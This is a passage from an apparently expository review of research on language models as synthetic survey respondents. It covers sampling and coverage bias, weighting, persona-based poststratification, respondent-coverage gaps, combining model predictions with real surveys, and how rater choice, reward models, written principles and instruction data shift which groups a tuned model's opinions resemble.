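Suppose a survey could reach 98% of adults in one country and 80% in another, and the adults it missed differed from the rest by 20 points on a yes-or-no question. The bias would be 0.4 points in the first country and 4 points in the second. A 4-point bias is enough to change a similarity score by about 0.04, far more than the 0.002 difference between DeepSeek-R1's scores with the United States and Chile. Undercoverage could not easily explain the gap of 0.11 between the United States and Egypt. Even if the survey had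 missed a fifth of Egyptian adults, the missing adults would have to differ from other Egyptians by about 55 points across the questions, always toward the model's answers.

The Cooperative Election Study, from which Aldahoul and colleagues built their scale of voters, takes its respondents from a pool kept by the polling company YouGov, while Pew begins with randomly chosen addresses. The study's organisers draw an adult at random from census data, then look for the pool member most similar in characteristics such as sex and race, so people who never joined the pool cannot be chosen, however typical they are. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, calls the study's respondents "nationally representative", and Chu and colleagues use the same phrase for Pew's sample, despite this difference in recruitment.

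Chooi checked the result against the 2024 presidential election, which supplies the true figure that Meng's identity needs. Before weighting, the study under-represented Trump voters. Adjusted for turnout, the correlation between responding and voting for Trump was −0.0030, compared with −0.0045 in 2016. Matching on demographic characteristics had not removed the under-representation, presumably because Trump voters join online pools at a lower rate than other voters of the same age, sex and race.

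California's 4,035 respondents gave an estimate of Trump's vote share about as accurate as a random sample of 13 people would give, and Wyoming's 88 respondents gave one about as accurate as a random sample of 17. These figures probably understate the accuracy because they include respondents who did not vote, but they still show how little a larger sample helps when the selection is skewed. Chooi attributes the error to nonresponse, but the calculation cannot distinguish people who ignored an invitation from people who were never in the pool.

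The study's final weights largely remove the error in Trump's vote share because the organisers adjust them to the actual election result. This adjustment doesn't guarantee accurate estimates of opinions on abortion or policing. If Trump voters in the pool hold more moderate views than those outside it, counting each of them more heavily will still leave the average too moderate.

This matters for the finding that tuned models are near the average Strong Democrat. That average depends on whether Strong Democrats in YouGov's pool resemble those outside it, though not on how many Republicans took part. If online pools attract people who follow politics closely, their strong partisans may have more consistently partisan views than strong partisans in general. The models would then be further to the left of ordinary Strong Democrats than the published scale shows.

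## Weighting, and asking a model to answer as each group

Some studies that compare models with people weight the people's answers, and others do not. OpinionQA applies Pew's weights. The formulas published by Durmus and colleagues for GlobalOpinionQA and by Liu and colleagues for the World Values Survey count every respondent equally. Hou and Wang point out that an unweighted comparison shows how close a model is to the people who answered. A weighted comparison can show how close it is to the population, provided the survey's adjustments work.

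### How far weighting moves the human answers

Suppose graduates make up 60% of a sample but only 38% of the population, and 70% of graduates support a policy, compared with 50% of non-graduates. Counting every respondent once gives 0.60 × 70 + 0.40 × 50, or 62% support. To match the population, the pollster counts each graduate as 0.38/0.60, or 0.63 of a person, and each non-graduate as 0.62/0.40, or 1.55 people. Weighted support is 0.38 × 70 + 0.62 × 50, or 57.6%.

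Weighting makes the estimate somewhat less precise because it gives more influence to the non-graduates, who are scarce in the sample. With these weights, a thousand respondents are about as informative as an unweighted random sample of 830.

A shift of 4.4 points can change a similarity score on a two-option question by 0.044. The score would fall from 0.97 to 0.93 for a model that gives 65% support, and rise from 0.88 to 0.92 for one that gives 50%. Published differences between groups are often about that size or smaller. GPT-4.1 was closer to Democrats than to Republicans by 0.047, and text-davinci-003 was closer to the richest Americans than to the poorest by 0.016.

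Published scores are averages over many questions, though, and weighting raises the score on some questions and lowers it on others. If the direction were random, a hundred shifts of 0.044 would typically change the average by only about 0.004. But the direction won't be random if the model leans towards the group with too many respondents. If the sample has too many graduates and a tuned model tends to answer as graduates do, an unweighted benchmark would overstate the model's closeness to the public on question after question.

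Weighting can also change estimates within a group. Kim (2026), in *Partial pooling beats synthetic respondents as estimators, not as covariates*, used a Korean survey of media habits to calculate the share of each sex and age group that used services such as YouTube. The weighted and unweighted shares differed by 2 percentage points on average and by 13 at most.

### Building a population out of personas

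Nobody can weight a model in this sense, because it has no respondents to count more or less. A researcher can, however, use persona prompting to ask the model for an answer as a member of each group, then average the answers by the groups' shares of the population:

estimate = sum over groups of (population share × model's answer as that group)

Survey researchers call this step poststratification when the answers come from people. If graduates are 38% of the population, and the model answers "support" 70% of the time as a graduate and 50% of the time as a non-graduate, the estimate is again 57.6%. The population shares can come from a census, so the synthetic population has the right proportion of graduates by construction.

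Choosing the groups is harder. *Answering the persona, not the person* describes TS2E, Sen and colleagues' adaptation of the total survey error framework to simulated surveys, which attributes errors to stages of the design. In their case study of vote choice in 2024, adding attitudes such as party identification and ideology to the persona was the change that helped most consistently. But the US census doesn't ask about party, so a researcher who builds personas this way has to take each group's share of the population from another survey, which has its own errors. Knowing someone's party also reveals much of their answer to a political question. Hou and Wang note that a test that supplies party is a different task from forecasting with demographics alone.

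Even perfect shares correct only part of the error. Hou and Wang split the total error into two sums:

error = sum of (share used − true share) × model's answer + sum of true share × (model's answer − people's answer)

Correct shares reduce the error in the mix of groups to zero, but they do nothing about errors in the groups' answers.

Correcting the groups' shares can even make the total worse. In an example from Hou and Wang, two groups each make up half the population, and support is 30% in one and 70% in the other, or 50% overall. A synthetic panel draws 70% of its members from the less supportive group, and the model overstates support by 10 points in both groups. The panel's total is 0.70 × 40 + 0.30 × 80, or 52%, only 2 points too high. With the correct shares, it rises to 60%. The extra members from the less supportive group had offset most of the error in the answers, so someone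 who saw only the totals might conclude that weighting had damaged a good panel.

There is good reason to expect errors of this kind, because persona prompting left gaps between groups on OpinionQA and produced caricatures of some countries. Kim cites a direct test in which Gordon and colleagues poststratified simulated respondents the same way as their human sample. This did not change the remaining error in the answer distributions.

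### When the persona decides too much

Models often exaggerate how much a person's characteristics determine their opinions, and a population total can hide this. Suppose, as an extreme case, that a model always says "support" when answering as a graduate and "oppose" when answering as anyone else. The poststratified result is 38% support and 62% opposition, which is about as divided as the real public, at 57.6% support and 42.4% opposition. But education accounts for all of the variation in the synthetic answers and only 4% of the variation in the real ones, because most of the real disagreement is between people with the same education.

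Models sometimes exaggerate how closely people's opinions follow their demographics. Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026), in *When Synthetic Users Fail*, gave two Claude and two Llama chat models the demographic details of respondents to the General Social Survey (GSS), a long-running American survey, and the World Values Survey (WVS). Americans' political leaning explained about 1.5% of the variation in their real answers about confidence in banks, but up to 67% of the variation in a model's answers. The larger models exaggerated at least as much as the smallest one.

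Chen and colleagues found that the models made gaps between groups two to four times too large and picked the wrong group as the most favourable in 50% to 72% of cases. For a team that wants to know which group favours something most, these errors are worse than random noise. The models also predicted individuals' answers no better than a simple table of how people with the same characteristics usually answer. On the American questions they at best matched the table, and on the WVS they were 11 to 22 percentage points less accurate.

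*Answering the persona, not the person* matches each synthetic respondent with one real person. It builds 14,000 personas from details about respondents in 28 European countries, including their personal values, and compares the synthetic and real answers to 15 attitude questions. For both people and models, it divides the variation that the persona explains by the total variation in the real answers. The result was 0.19 for the real people, 0.47 for GPT-5-mini and 0.62 for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

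The synthetic answers correlated more strongly with the typical answer for someone with that profile (0.55 and 0.59) than real people's answers did (0.44). Their correlation with the matched person's own answers was below 0.3. This result is partly encouraging for poststratification, which uses only group averages and so needs answers close to the typical one. But each model also shifted all its answers by a different amount, and averaging over groups does not remove that shift.

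Asking a model the same question repeatedly does not reproduce the differences among people who share a profile. When the experimenters gave a model the same persona repeatedly, its answers varied only 12% as much as real people's answers vary around the answers predicted from their profiles.

### More synthetic respondents

Generating more respondents is cheap, but it reduces only the random part of the error. Hou and Wang write the expected squared error of an average over M independent synthetic answers as

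variance of the synthetic answers / M + bias²

Suppose 45% of people support a policy, and the model answers "support" 50% of the time. The typical error is about 7.1 points with 100 synthetic respondents and 5.0 points with 10,000. Adding more respondents can never bring it below 5 points.

As the number of synthetic respondents grows, the reported margin of error shrinks around the wrong number. Hou and Wang calculate that a standard 95% confidence interval would contain the true 45% 81% of the time with 100 synthetic respondents, but only 11% of the time with 1,000. Meng's very large skewed samples have the same problem, but here the researcher can quickly make the sample as large as they like.

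### Real respondents with no synthetic neighbour

Even if a model got every group's answers to every question right, its synthetic respondents could still combine those answers in ways no real person does. For example, a panel can have the right number of people who attend religious services every week and the right number who support legal abortion, but no one who does both.

Kumagae and Kaneko (2026), in *Silicon Samples Match the Answers but Not the Respondents*, tested this. They drew 100 questions each from the American part of the WVS (2,594 respondents) and the 2024 American National Election Studies (ANES, 5,453 respondents). They sorted the respondents into groups, such as women in their thirties, by up to eight characteristics, and had six models generate 100 synthetic respondents for each group. The models answered one question at a time and were given up to three of the same synthetic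 respondent's earlier answers, so that later answers could be consistent with them.

The distance between two respondents is the average difference between their answers. For each real person, the researchers measured the distance to the nearest synthetic respondent and to the nearest other real person in the group. They took the 95th percentile of each set of distances, which describes people who are hard to match, and divided the synthetic figure by the human one. They call this ratio the respondent coverage gap. A second sample of real people scores 1.00. A score of 1.27 means hard-to-match people are 27% farther from the nearest synthetic respondent than from the nearest other person.

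| Source of the respondents | WVS | WVS, answer shares corrected | ANES | ANES, answer shares corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 1.272 | 1.150 | 1.370 | 1.232 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 1.218 | 1.126 | 1.353 | 1.178 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 1.273 | 1.145 | 1.347 | 1.217 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 1.199 | 1.137 | 1.332 | 1.194 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 1.269 | 1.140 | 1.346 | 1.202 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.275 | 1.147 | 1.277 | 1.198 |
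| Each answer drawn separately from the real shares | 1.158 | – | 1.250 | – |
| Statistical model that also links pairs of answers | 1.041 | – | 1.091 | – |

All six models did worse than a procedure that invents each respondent by drawing each answer independently of the others, in the proportions real people gave. The procedure had an advantage because the researchers fitted it to the same people they then compared it with, while the models had no such data.

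Most of that advantage disappears in the columns with corrected shares. For these, the researchers altered the synthetic answers until the shares on every question matched the real ones within each group, which is more than any weighting scheme could achieve. The models then did better than the separate draws, so they capture some of the relationships between answers. They still did worse than the statistical model that links pairs of answers, and worse still than a second human sample.

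Llama's simulated respondents resembled common types of people, leaving unusual people without a match. On the ANES, GPT-5.4 nano, Qwen and GPT-OSS tended to produce combinations of answers unlike those of any real respondent.

Larger panels improved the results only slowly. With 10,000 synthetic respondents per group, the three models tested at that size scored between 1.09 and 1.13 on the WVS, while separate draws reached 1.00. If the trend continued, those models would need at least half a million respondents per group to match 100 real people. Stronger models, more reasoning and a full record of earlier answers narrowed the gap in most cases. A few of these set-ups did slightly better than separate draws, but none matched the statistical model.

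Williams, Weeber and colleagues (2026) tested a related property in *Beyond Marginal Distributions*, at the coarser level of group averages. If the groups that value religion most also value obedience most, for example, the average answers to the two questions are correlated across groups. They calculated this correlation for pairs of WVS questions across ten groups, such as Germans, women and conservatives, using weighted human answers. They did the same for a small model, Phi-3, under persona prompting, and for OpinionGPT, a set of Phi-3 versions each trained further on Reddit posts by members of one group.

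Under persona prompting, the correlations between opinions barely resembled those in the human data. Agreement between the two was 0.16, where shuffled data scored 0 and two random halves of the human sample scored 0.999. OpinionGPT scored 0.09, although it matched human answers to individual questions better than persona prompting did. So a change that improves the usual similarity score can leave the correlations between opinions no closer to the human ones, or slightly further from them.

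Phi-3 is a small model, and the test covered only ten overlapping groups. The test is also easy in principle, because it uses only group averages. Kumagae and Kaneko show that drawing each answer separately from a group's real answers scores 0.994, about as well as real people do, even though the answers given to any one simulated person don't fit together. Failing the test therefore shows that a model has the groups' averages wrong, but passing it doesn't show that the model produces realistic individuals.

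All of this matters when someone asks which opinions go together or compares answers to one question with answers to another, which is much of what people use surveys for. It makes little difference to someone who needs only a single percentage for the whole population.

### How many people a simulation is worth

In *What Is a Simulated Respondent Worth?*, Bang, Kim and colleagues (2026) express a model's accuracy in estimating a single percentage as a number of respondents. A simulation is worth r respondents if its average squared error equals that of a random sample of r people. They tested sixteen models on 961 questions from older surveys and on 250 from polls conducted in October and early November 2026, after all the models had been trained. Most of the models stated percentages directly instead of answering as individual people.

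The models' estimates were as accurate as a random sample of between 6 and 23 people on the older surveys, where Claude Fable 5.2 did best, and between 7 and 49 on the new polls. On an evenly divided question, a random sample of 23 people typically misses the true figure by about 10 points, and a sample of 49 misses it by about 7. For comparison, assuming an even split across the options was as accurate as asking 4 people. Using another population's real answer to the same question was as accurate as asking 10, which was better than any of the five open models.

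Accuracy varies a lot around these averages. The best model did better than its average on three-quarters of the older questions, but the worst tenth of the questions accounted for half of its squared error. It was as accurate as a sample of 345 people on the GSS questions, but only as accurate as a sample of between 13 and 79 on the other six survey programmes, so it may have memorised some published GSS results. The new polls are the fairer test, though most come from the United States and western Europe, where every model does better.

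Using personas to simulate sixteen individuals did not consistently beat asking the model for the percentages. Using more models hardly helped, because they make the same mistakes. On the older surveys, all sixteen models together were as informative as 25 respondents, whereas they would have been as informative as 207 if their errors had been unrelated.

A simulation is more useful alongside a real survey. Bang and colleagues combine the two by treating the model's figure as if it came from r extra respondents:

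estimate = (n × survey's figure + r × model's figure) / (n + r)

If support is 60% among 100 people surveyed and a model worth 23 people predicts 50%, the combined estimate is 58.1%. Averaged over many questions, such estimates are as accurate as a survey of 123 people. In a survey of 5,000, the same model increases the effective sample size by less than half a percent. The estimate for any one question moves towards the model's figure whether or not that figure is right.

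### Small groups

The case for synthetic respondents ought to be strongest for small groups, where a survey may have only a handful of people. Pollsters already use partial pooling for such groups. If a survey reaches five women over seventy, a statistical model estimates the group's answers partly from those five and partly from the answers of other women and other older people. The fewer people a group has, the more its estimate depends on the other respondents. Multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP) produces these estimates and then poststratifies them.

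Kim compared synthetic respondents with this remedy, and registered the design and the criteria for judging which did better before running the main comparison. The task was to estimate how many people in each of fourteen sex and age groups used various media services, given between 50 and 800 real respondents, so it tested estimates of habits rather than opinions. Partial pooling with 100 respondents was as accurate as simple group averages with nearly 400.

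The table gives the average error, in percentage points, for the hardest test, in which the real sample contained nobody from the group in question.

| Method | 50 real respondents | 800 real respondents |
|---|---|---|
| Synthetic panel as a starting estimate, updated with real answers | 14.4 | 14.4 |
| Partial pooling without a model | 11.1 | 4.6 |

The method starts from the synthetic panel's figure for a group and moves it towards the answers of real people in that group. If no real people in that group respond, the figure doesn't move, so the panel's error stays the same however many people in other groups respond.

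Estimating the panel's typical error from the real respondents and subtracting it worked better, reducing the error to 9.5 points with 50 respondents. This method beat partial pooling in 92.5% of repeated draws, but the registered rule required 97.5%, and the advantage had disappeared by 100 respondents.

In an analysis outside the registered plan, Kim then added the panel's figures to the partial-pooling model as one more predictor, with their weight estimated from the real data. With 50 respondents, the panel that Gemini generated cut the error from 11.1 to 8.3 points, and it still helped a little with 800. A panel from another model, EXAONE, helped much less. So the panels did contain some information about groups the survey had missed, and the earlier methods had used it badly.

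The panel also had a coverage error that better answers from the model would not fix. Its source of personas contained nobody under nineteen, so its "teenagers" were all nineteen, while the survey's were aged ten to nineteen.

Bang and colleagues got much better results for groups when they gave the model a real poll result to start from. When asked how groups such as younger voters or party members would answer, Claude Fable 5.2 was as informative as polling 27 members of the group. When the prompt included the poll's overall result for the same question, that number rose to 163. Much of the gain comes from simple arithmetic. If a model puts the public at 50% and young people at 62%, and the poll finds 56% overall, adding the model's 12-point gap to the poll's figure gives 68%. The model's estimate for young people is probably too low for the same reason as its estimate for the public, and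 subtracting one from the other cancels the shared error.

In this study, a statistical model that pooled across groups without a simulation provided only as much information as 16 respondents. That seems to contradict Kim's finding, but this model had only published group totals, whereas Kim's had data from individual respondents. The result is also hard to reconcile with the inflated gaps that Chen and colleagues found, since adding an inflated gap to a correct total would give a wrong answer. The difference may come from the task, because Chen and colleagues' models answered as individuals, while the models in this study estimated percentages for a group.

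### Correcting a model with a real sample

A biased model can still make a survey more precise if real answers correct it. Wei and Zhu (2026), in *Using AI Predictions to Augment Rather Than Replace Surveys*, use a method called prediction-powered inference. It needs a survey, a much larger file that describes people but lacks their answers, and a model that predicts answers from the descriptions:

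estimate = average prediction in the large file + average of (real answer − prediction) in the survey

Suppose the model predicts an average of 55% support for a policy across three million people in a census file. Among the survey's respondents, it predicts 54%, but 58% support the policy. The model's prediction for respondents is 4 points too low, so adding 4 points to the census average gives an estimate of 59%. If every prediction had been 20 points lower, the correction would have been 24 points and the estimate would still be 59%.

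The survey becomes more precise because it only has to measure the variation in people's answers that the model fails to predict. If a well-scaled model predicts a fraction R² of the variation, a survey of n people becomes about as precise as a survey of n/(1 − R²) people without the model. A model that explains 10% of the variation therefore improves precision about as much as interviewing 11% more people.

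Wei and Zhu tried this on 37 questions from the GSS, most of them about opinions, and 46 from a national health survey, with more than three million census records as the large file. Conventional statistical learning, trained on survey answers, gave gains equivalent to 7% to 12% more respondents. The best language models gave gains equivalent to 2.8% more respondents on the GSS and 2.6% more on the health survey.

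Language models have one advantage here because they need no earlier answers to the same question, so they could be useful for a new one. GPT-5-mini predicted people's ratings of their own health about as well as a conventional method trained on 1,000 respondents.

This approach and the pooling that Bang and colleagues propose suit different surveys. Pooling adds a fixed number of respondents, perhaps 23, so it helps small surveys most, at the price of importing the model's errors. Correction adds a percentage, so at 2.8% it would add about 3 respondents to a survey of 100 and 140 to one of 5,000, and it does not import the model's bias. (The models and questions differ between the two studies, so these figures are only a rough guide.)

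Correction can also add noise if the predictions vary a lot but have little to do with the real answers. In *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* (2025), Hou and Wang show that scaling the predictions down according to how well they track the answers can prevent this. In one setting, on diet, scaled correction gained up to about 14%, while unscaled correction lost precision.

The method has two further limits. It corrects an estimate but not the synthetic answers behind it, as *Valid Survey Simulations with Limited Human Data* notes, so anyone who reuses those answers for another purpose still gets the original bias. It also treats the survey as the standard. If Trump voters avoid the survey, the correction will pull the estimate towards the people who answered. Wei and Zhu say that their method does not repair nonresponse or coverage error.

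### The survey profession's position

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) received its task force's report on AI in May 2026. AAPOR's executive council commissioned and accepted the report, but the opinions in it are those of its authors, Rothschild and colleagues. They conclude that AI will reshape survey research but not replace it, and they rate synthetic responses as the riskiest of the main uses they consider.

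Survey methodologists accept some uses of model-generated answers more readily than others. A researcher can have a model fill in a draft questionnaire many times to find broken routing or confusing questions before respondents see it. Using synthetic answers to fill gaps in real data is riskier, particularly for groups with few or no real respondents. Methodologists object most strongly to companies that sell "samples" with no people in them, and avoid the term "synthetic sample" because no sampling has taken place. They ask researchers who use AI to disclose what they used it for, how many human respondents took part, and how people checked the results.

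Rothschild and colleagues also argue that a survey without people falls largely outside total survey error, because that framework is built around the human respondent. TS2E assumes the framework can be adapted. The two positions are closer than they sound, because Hou and Wang define the error in a model's answers for each group without interviewing anybody, but measuring that error requires either real answers from the group or an assumption about how those answers would compare with answers from elsewhere.

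The task force expects synthetic responses to be less accurate for populations that cost more to reach, which is where they would be most useful. The results of Bang and colleagues are consistent with this. On questions from the African and Latin American survey programmes and from GlobalOpinionQA, even the best model's answers were only as informative as those of 13 to 17 human respondents.

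## How preference tuning changes whom a model resembles

Tuning can change which people a model resembles by moving the model to the other side of some questions. It can also leave the model on the same side but concentrate its answers more heavily there, so that it resembles groups whose members mostly agree with one another. Similarity scores reflect both effects, so it is hard to tell which one caused a change in the score.

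### Shift and concentration

Suppose a base model assigns a probability of 55% to the answer that supports a policy. In group A, 58% of people support it, and in group B, 80% do. The model's Wasserstein similarity is then 0.97 with A and 0.75 with B.

Raising both of the model's probabilities to the eighth power gives about 0.0084 (0.55⁸) and 0.0017 (0.45⁸). Dividing each by their sum increases support from 55% to 83%. The scores swap, to 0.75 with A and 0.97 with B, so the nearest group changes from A to B even though the model still favours the same side.

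A real move towards supporters of the policy can produce the same 83%. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, give the formula for the model that reinforcement learning aims at:

new probability of a reply = base probability × exp(β × reward) / Z

Here β sets how much the reward counts, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. If the reward is the logarithm of the base probability, so that replies score well for being typical, then β = 7 gives exactly the eighth power. If the reward instead favours one political side enough to multiply its odds by four, 55% also becomes 83%.

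A second question distinguishes the two cases. Suppose it asks about another policy that the same political side backs, and the base model supports this policy with 45% probability.

| | First policy | Second policy |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 55% | 45% |
| After concentration | 83% | 17% |
| After a shift | 83% | 77% |

A study has to report more than average similarity. For each question, it should give the model's favoured option before and after tuning, and the probability the model puts on that option. It should also sharpen the base model's answers until they are as concentrated as the tuned model's, then compare them with every group's answers. If the sharpened base model is closest to the same groups as the tuned model, concentration is enough to explain the change. The study should also report refusal rates, because deleting refusals can look like a change in either the favoured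 option or the concentration.

All this assumes that the base model already favours one side. *The Political Preferences of LLMs* (2024) gave base models a set of political tests and found their results mostly indistinguishable from those of a hypothetical model answering at random. Raising probabilities to a power leaves an exact 50/50 split unchanged, so if a model with no preference ends up firmly on one side, something other than concentration must have determined which side.

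Existing studies partly show whether tuning concentrates a model's answers or shifts them to the other side. Text-davinci-003's collapse onto single answers shows that concentration can be extreme. Aldahoul and colleagues' voter scale counts only the side a model favours, so concentration alone would not move a model along it. Qwen's share of conservative answers fell from 46% to 20%, so at least a quarter of its favoured answers changed sides. That is a shift, unless the base model was almost evenly split on many of those answers.

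### The people who rate replies

If tuning shifts a model's opinions, an obvious explanation is that raters reward the opinions they hold. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) reports a voluntary survey of OpenAI's early raters. Of the 21 who answered, 45% were American and 30% Filipino. For OpenAI's InstructGPT, *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) reports 22% Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American.

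These figures also have a nonresponse problem. OpenAI hired about 40 contractors for InstructGPT, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback: Whose Culture, Whose Values, Whose Perspectives?* (2024), and the demographic survey was voluntary. Only 19 people answered a satisfaction survey sent with it. If about as many answered the demographic questions, each of those percentages represents three or four people, and about half the raters are missing.

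Anthropic's public helpfulness and harmlessness dataset (HH) contains 169,352 comparisons from 115 people, an average of nearly 1,500 each. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) lists it as not balanced on age, gender or ethnicity. The dataset also does not show which rater made which comparison, so nobody can check whether, say, older raters chose differently.

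A close match between a model's opinions and its raters' would not prove that the raters shaped the model's opinions. OpenAI told raters to judge whether replies were helpful, truthful and harmless, not whether they agreed with them. The company also changed the example replies, and sometimes the underlying model, between the versions that outsiders compared. If a model and its raters both resemble educated liberals, the model may have picked up the resemblance from the example replies.

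The published nationalities of InstructGPT's raters do not fit well with the idea that raters pass on the opinions of their countries, either. If they did, the model should have been pulled towards the Philippines and Bangladesh at least as much as towards the United States. The amount of RLHF also did not have a strong effect in the Anthropic model that Durmus and colleagues tested.

Better evidence comes from varying only the raters. Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany through the online panel Prolific. Each person rated five replies to gender-related prompts on five qualities, including toxicity and emotional awareness. Men rated the replies as 18% less toxic than women did, and conservatives rated them as 27% more emotionally aware than liberals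 did.

The researchers then used DPO to tune separate copies of seven models on equal numbers of ratings from contrasting groups. Copies tuned on liberals' ratings improved 5.0 percentage points more on emotional awareness than copies tuned on conservatives' ratings. Copies tuned on White raters' ratings improved 4.7 points more on the same quality than copies tuned on Black raters' ratings, and copies tuned on women's ratings improved 3.4 points more on toxicity than copies tuned on men's.

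So the identity of the raters can change a model's behaviour. But these are measures of tone, which can become more considerate while the model's answer on gun control stays the same. Raters within each group also disagreed considerably about toxicity, with agreement between 0.33 and 0.44, where 1 is perfect.

When raters disagreed, keeping every rating reduced toxicity 53% more than replacing the ratings with the majority's verdict. Two developers using the same raters could therefore get noticeably different models.

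### What reward models favour

In classic RLHF, raters influence the language model only through the reward model. The usual assumption is that the share of raters who prefer the first of two replies is

exp(first reward) / (exp(first reward) + exp(second reward))

A gap of 0.2 between the rewards corresponds to 55% of raters choosing the first reply, and a gap of 1.6 to 83%.

*Reward Model Perspectives* (Elle, 2025) applied this scale to seven open reward models. Each model scored every answer option for a survey question as if it were a reply. Elle took the exponential of each score and divided it by the sum of the exponentials to get a distribution over answers. A reward model writes no text, so it cannot refuse or give an off-topic answer.

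The main test compared model answers to 493 OpinionQA questions with ordered options against the answers of 60 American groups, using Wasserstein distance. A second test used Jensen-Shannon distance and PRISM, a collection of people's choices among chatbot replies.

The reward models differed widely in how well they matched people overall. On PRISM, similarity to all respondents ranged from 0.732 for Beaver to 0.930 for Pythia 7B. The models were much more alike in which groups they matched best. On OpinionQA, the average correlation between two models' rankings of groups was 0.67. It was 0.91 for income groups and 0.83 for political parties, but only 0.42 for education and 0.30 for ethnicity.

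Elle concludes that the models best match people from the American South with less formal education. People earning under $30,000 and those who named a party other than the main two also ranked near the top. Very liberal and very conservative people, atheists, and Hindus ranked near the bottom. People aged 65 and over ranked below every younger group.

This is almost the reverse of the educated, liberal profile of OpenAI's later tuned models. It looks much more like the profile of base models, which matched poorer people well and older people badly. Base models could have that profile because their answers are spread almost evenly across the options. The same may be true of reward models, since small gaps between their scores turn into nearly even percentages.

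The percentages also depend on a choice of scale. If a reward model scores "support" 0.2 higher than "oppose", Elle's method gives 55% support, which is closest to group A in the earlier example. If a developer uses the same reward model with β = 8 to tune a language model that starts at 50/50, the formula gives 83%, which is closest to group B. A reward model can therefore resemble one group while tuning with it moves a language model towards another.

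Elle argues that reward models that rank replies the same way will produce the same tuned model. The formula does not support this, since the result also depends on the size of the gaps between the replies' scores and on the language model's starting probabilities. A reward model's rankings also do not always transfer to the tuned model. The reward model behind Starling, one of the seven, ranked countries much as Americans do, but Starling itself did not pick up that ranking.

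The other results are less uniform. Elle gave the reward models questions that invite a stereotype, such as who is likely to have planted a bomb when a Christian and a Muslim both fled the scene. Beaver and another model, DeBERTa, tended to score the stereotyped answer highest, while two Pythia models tended to favour "unknown". On a separate set of sentences, the model Ultra gave its top score to the stereotype 46% of the time and to its opposite 35% of the time. Several others hardly distinguished between the two.

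Elle also tried persona prompting on the reward models, with a short biography, an instruction to answer as a member of a group, or an earlier survey answer. The effects were small, and most of the models matched the target groups better without the persona. A developer who lacks conservative raters probably can't replace them by telling a reward model like these to judge as a conservative. (Elle gathered most of the data in 2024 and used one question format, so newer reward models may respond better.)

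Developers usually build a reward model by training an existing language model further, and it keeps some of that model's leanings in addition to the preferences it learns from raters. Christian and colleagues gave ten reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and recorded how each model scored every possible one-token reply. A reward model built on Google's Gemma scored variations of "Love" highest, while one built on Meta's Llama scored variations of "Freedom" highest, although the same developer had trained both on the same human judgements.

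Across 54 versions of the question, Llama-based reward models gave relatively high scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based ones to words about relationships. The base versions of Llama and Gemma showed the same difference in their probabilities, before any tuning. The difference was surprisingly durable when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data.

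One-word answers are very different from opinions on taxation. Still, even with a perfect sample of raters, a developer could get different rewards from the same judgements by starting with a different base model.

### Written principles

Anthropic's constitutional AI replaces some of the human judgements with a written list of principles. A model compares two replies according to a principle such as "Choose the response that is most respectful", and its choices train the reward model. Whoever writes the list might influence whose opinions the tuned model resembles.

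In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) asked the public to write a constitution for a chatbot. They recruited 1,002 American adults to match the population on age, gender, income and region. Participants proposed rules and cast 38,252 votes on one another's proposals. Moderation left 275 usable statements.

The researchers used the votes to divide participants into two opinion groups, then multiplied each statement's agreement rate in one group by its rate in the other. They kept statements with a product of at least about 0.72. A statement with 90% agreement in one group and 85% in the other scores 0.77 and is kept, while one with 99% and 60% scores 0.59 and is dropped, even though most people in both groups agree with it.

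About half the ideas in the public's list overlapped with Anthropic's. The public's list put more weight on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility, and it more often described what a model should do than what it should avoid. The researchers then trained one model on each list and kept everything else the same, including the base model, the human judgements of helpfulness and the number of training steps.

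On OpinionQA, using principles from a representative public did not measurably change which ideological groups the model resembled more than others, but it made the model 2 to 3 percentage points less similar to every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues attribute the drop to refusals, since the model with the public's principles more often declined to give subjective opinions.

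Two things make this result less surprising. People who want a chatbot to be impartial are asking it not to answer as they would, and the selection rule removed most of the statements that divided the two groups, so little was left that could pull the model towards either. The experiment is good evidence that changing who writes the principles need not change a model's politics, but it can't show what a partisan list would do.

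The sample also had a coverage problem. The researchers excluded people unfamiliar with generative AI because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They point out that 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but the filter may have excluded the large minority who had not. Their recruitment company also could not balance the sample on race.

The public's principles did change other behaviour. The model trained on them scored lower than the model trained on Anthropic's principles on all nine kinds of social bias in a standard test. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, it explained why scientists consider the landing real, while the other model refused to answer.

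### Example replies and the stages of tuning

The strongest evidence suggests that models acquire their stances during instruction tuning. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed four small base models from the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families through instruction tuning and then preference tuning. At regular intervals they asked each model 550 questions, 50 on each of eleven topics such as immigration and abortion, and collected five free-text replies to each question. They used GPT-4o to estimate how likely each reply was to support, oppose or take no side on the topic. Its classifications matched the researchers' in 92% of a sample of 100.

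The instruction tuning used two popular sets of example replies. WildChat consists of real conversations between users and GPT-3.5, and 72% of its relevant replies were neutral. Alpaca consists of synthetic tasks and answers, and 67% of its relevant replies took a supportive stance.

The models moved towards whichever dataset they were trained on. On immigration, training on WildChat raised the 3-billion-parameter Llama model's probability of a neutral reply by 0.38, mostly in the first tenth of training. Alpaca raised it by only 0.01 but raised the probability of a supportive reply by 0.15. Neither dataset was designed to teach political values.

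This fits the earlier finding that Yi moved towards American opinion without any preference tuning. It may also explain why models from different companies can end up with similar positions. If developers train a new model on replies from existing assistants, such as those in WildChat, it can adopt an older model's stances regardless of who its own raters are.

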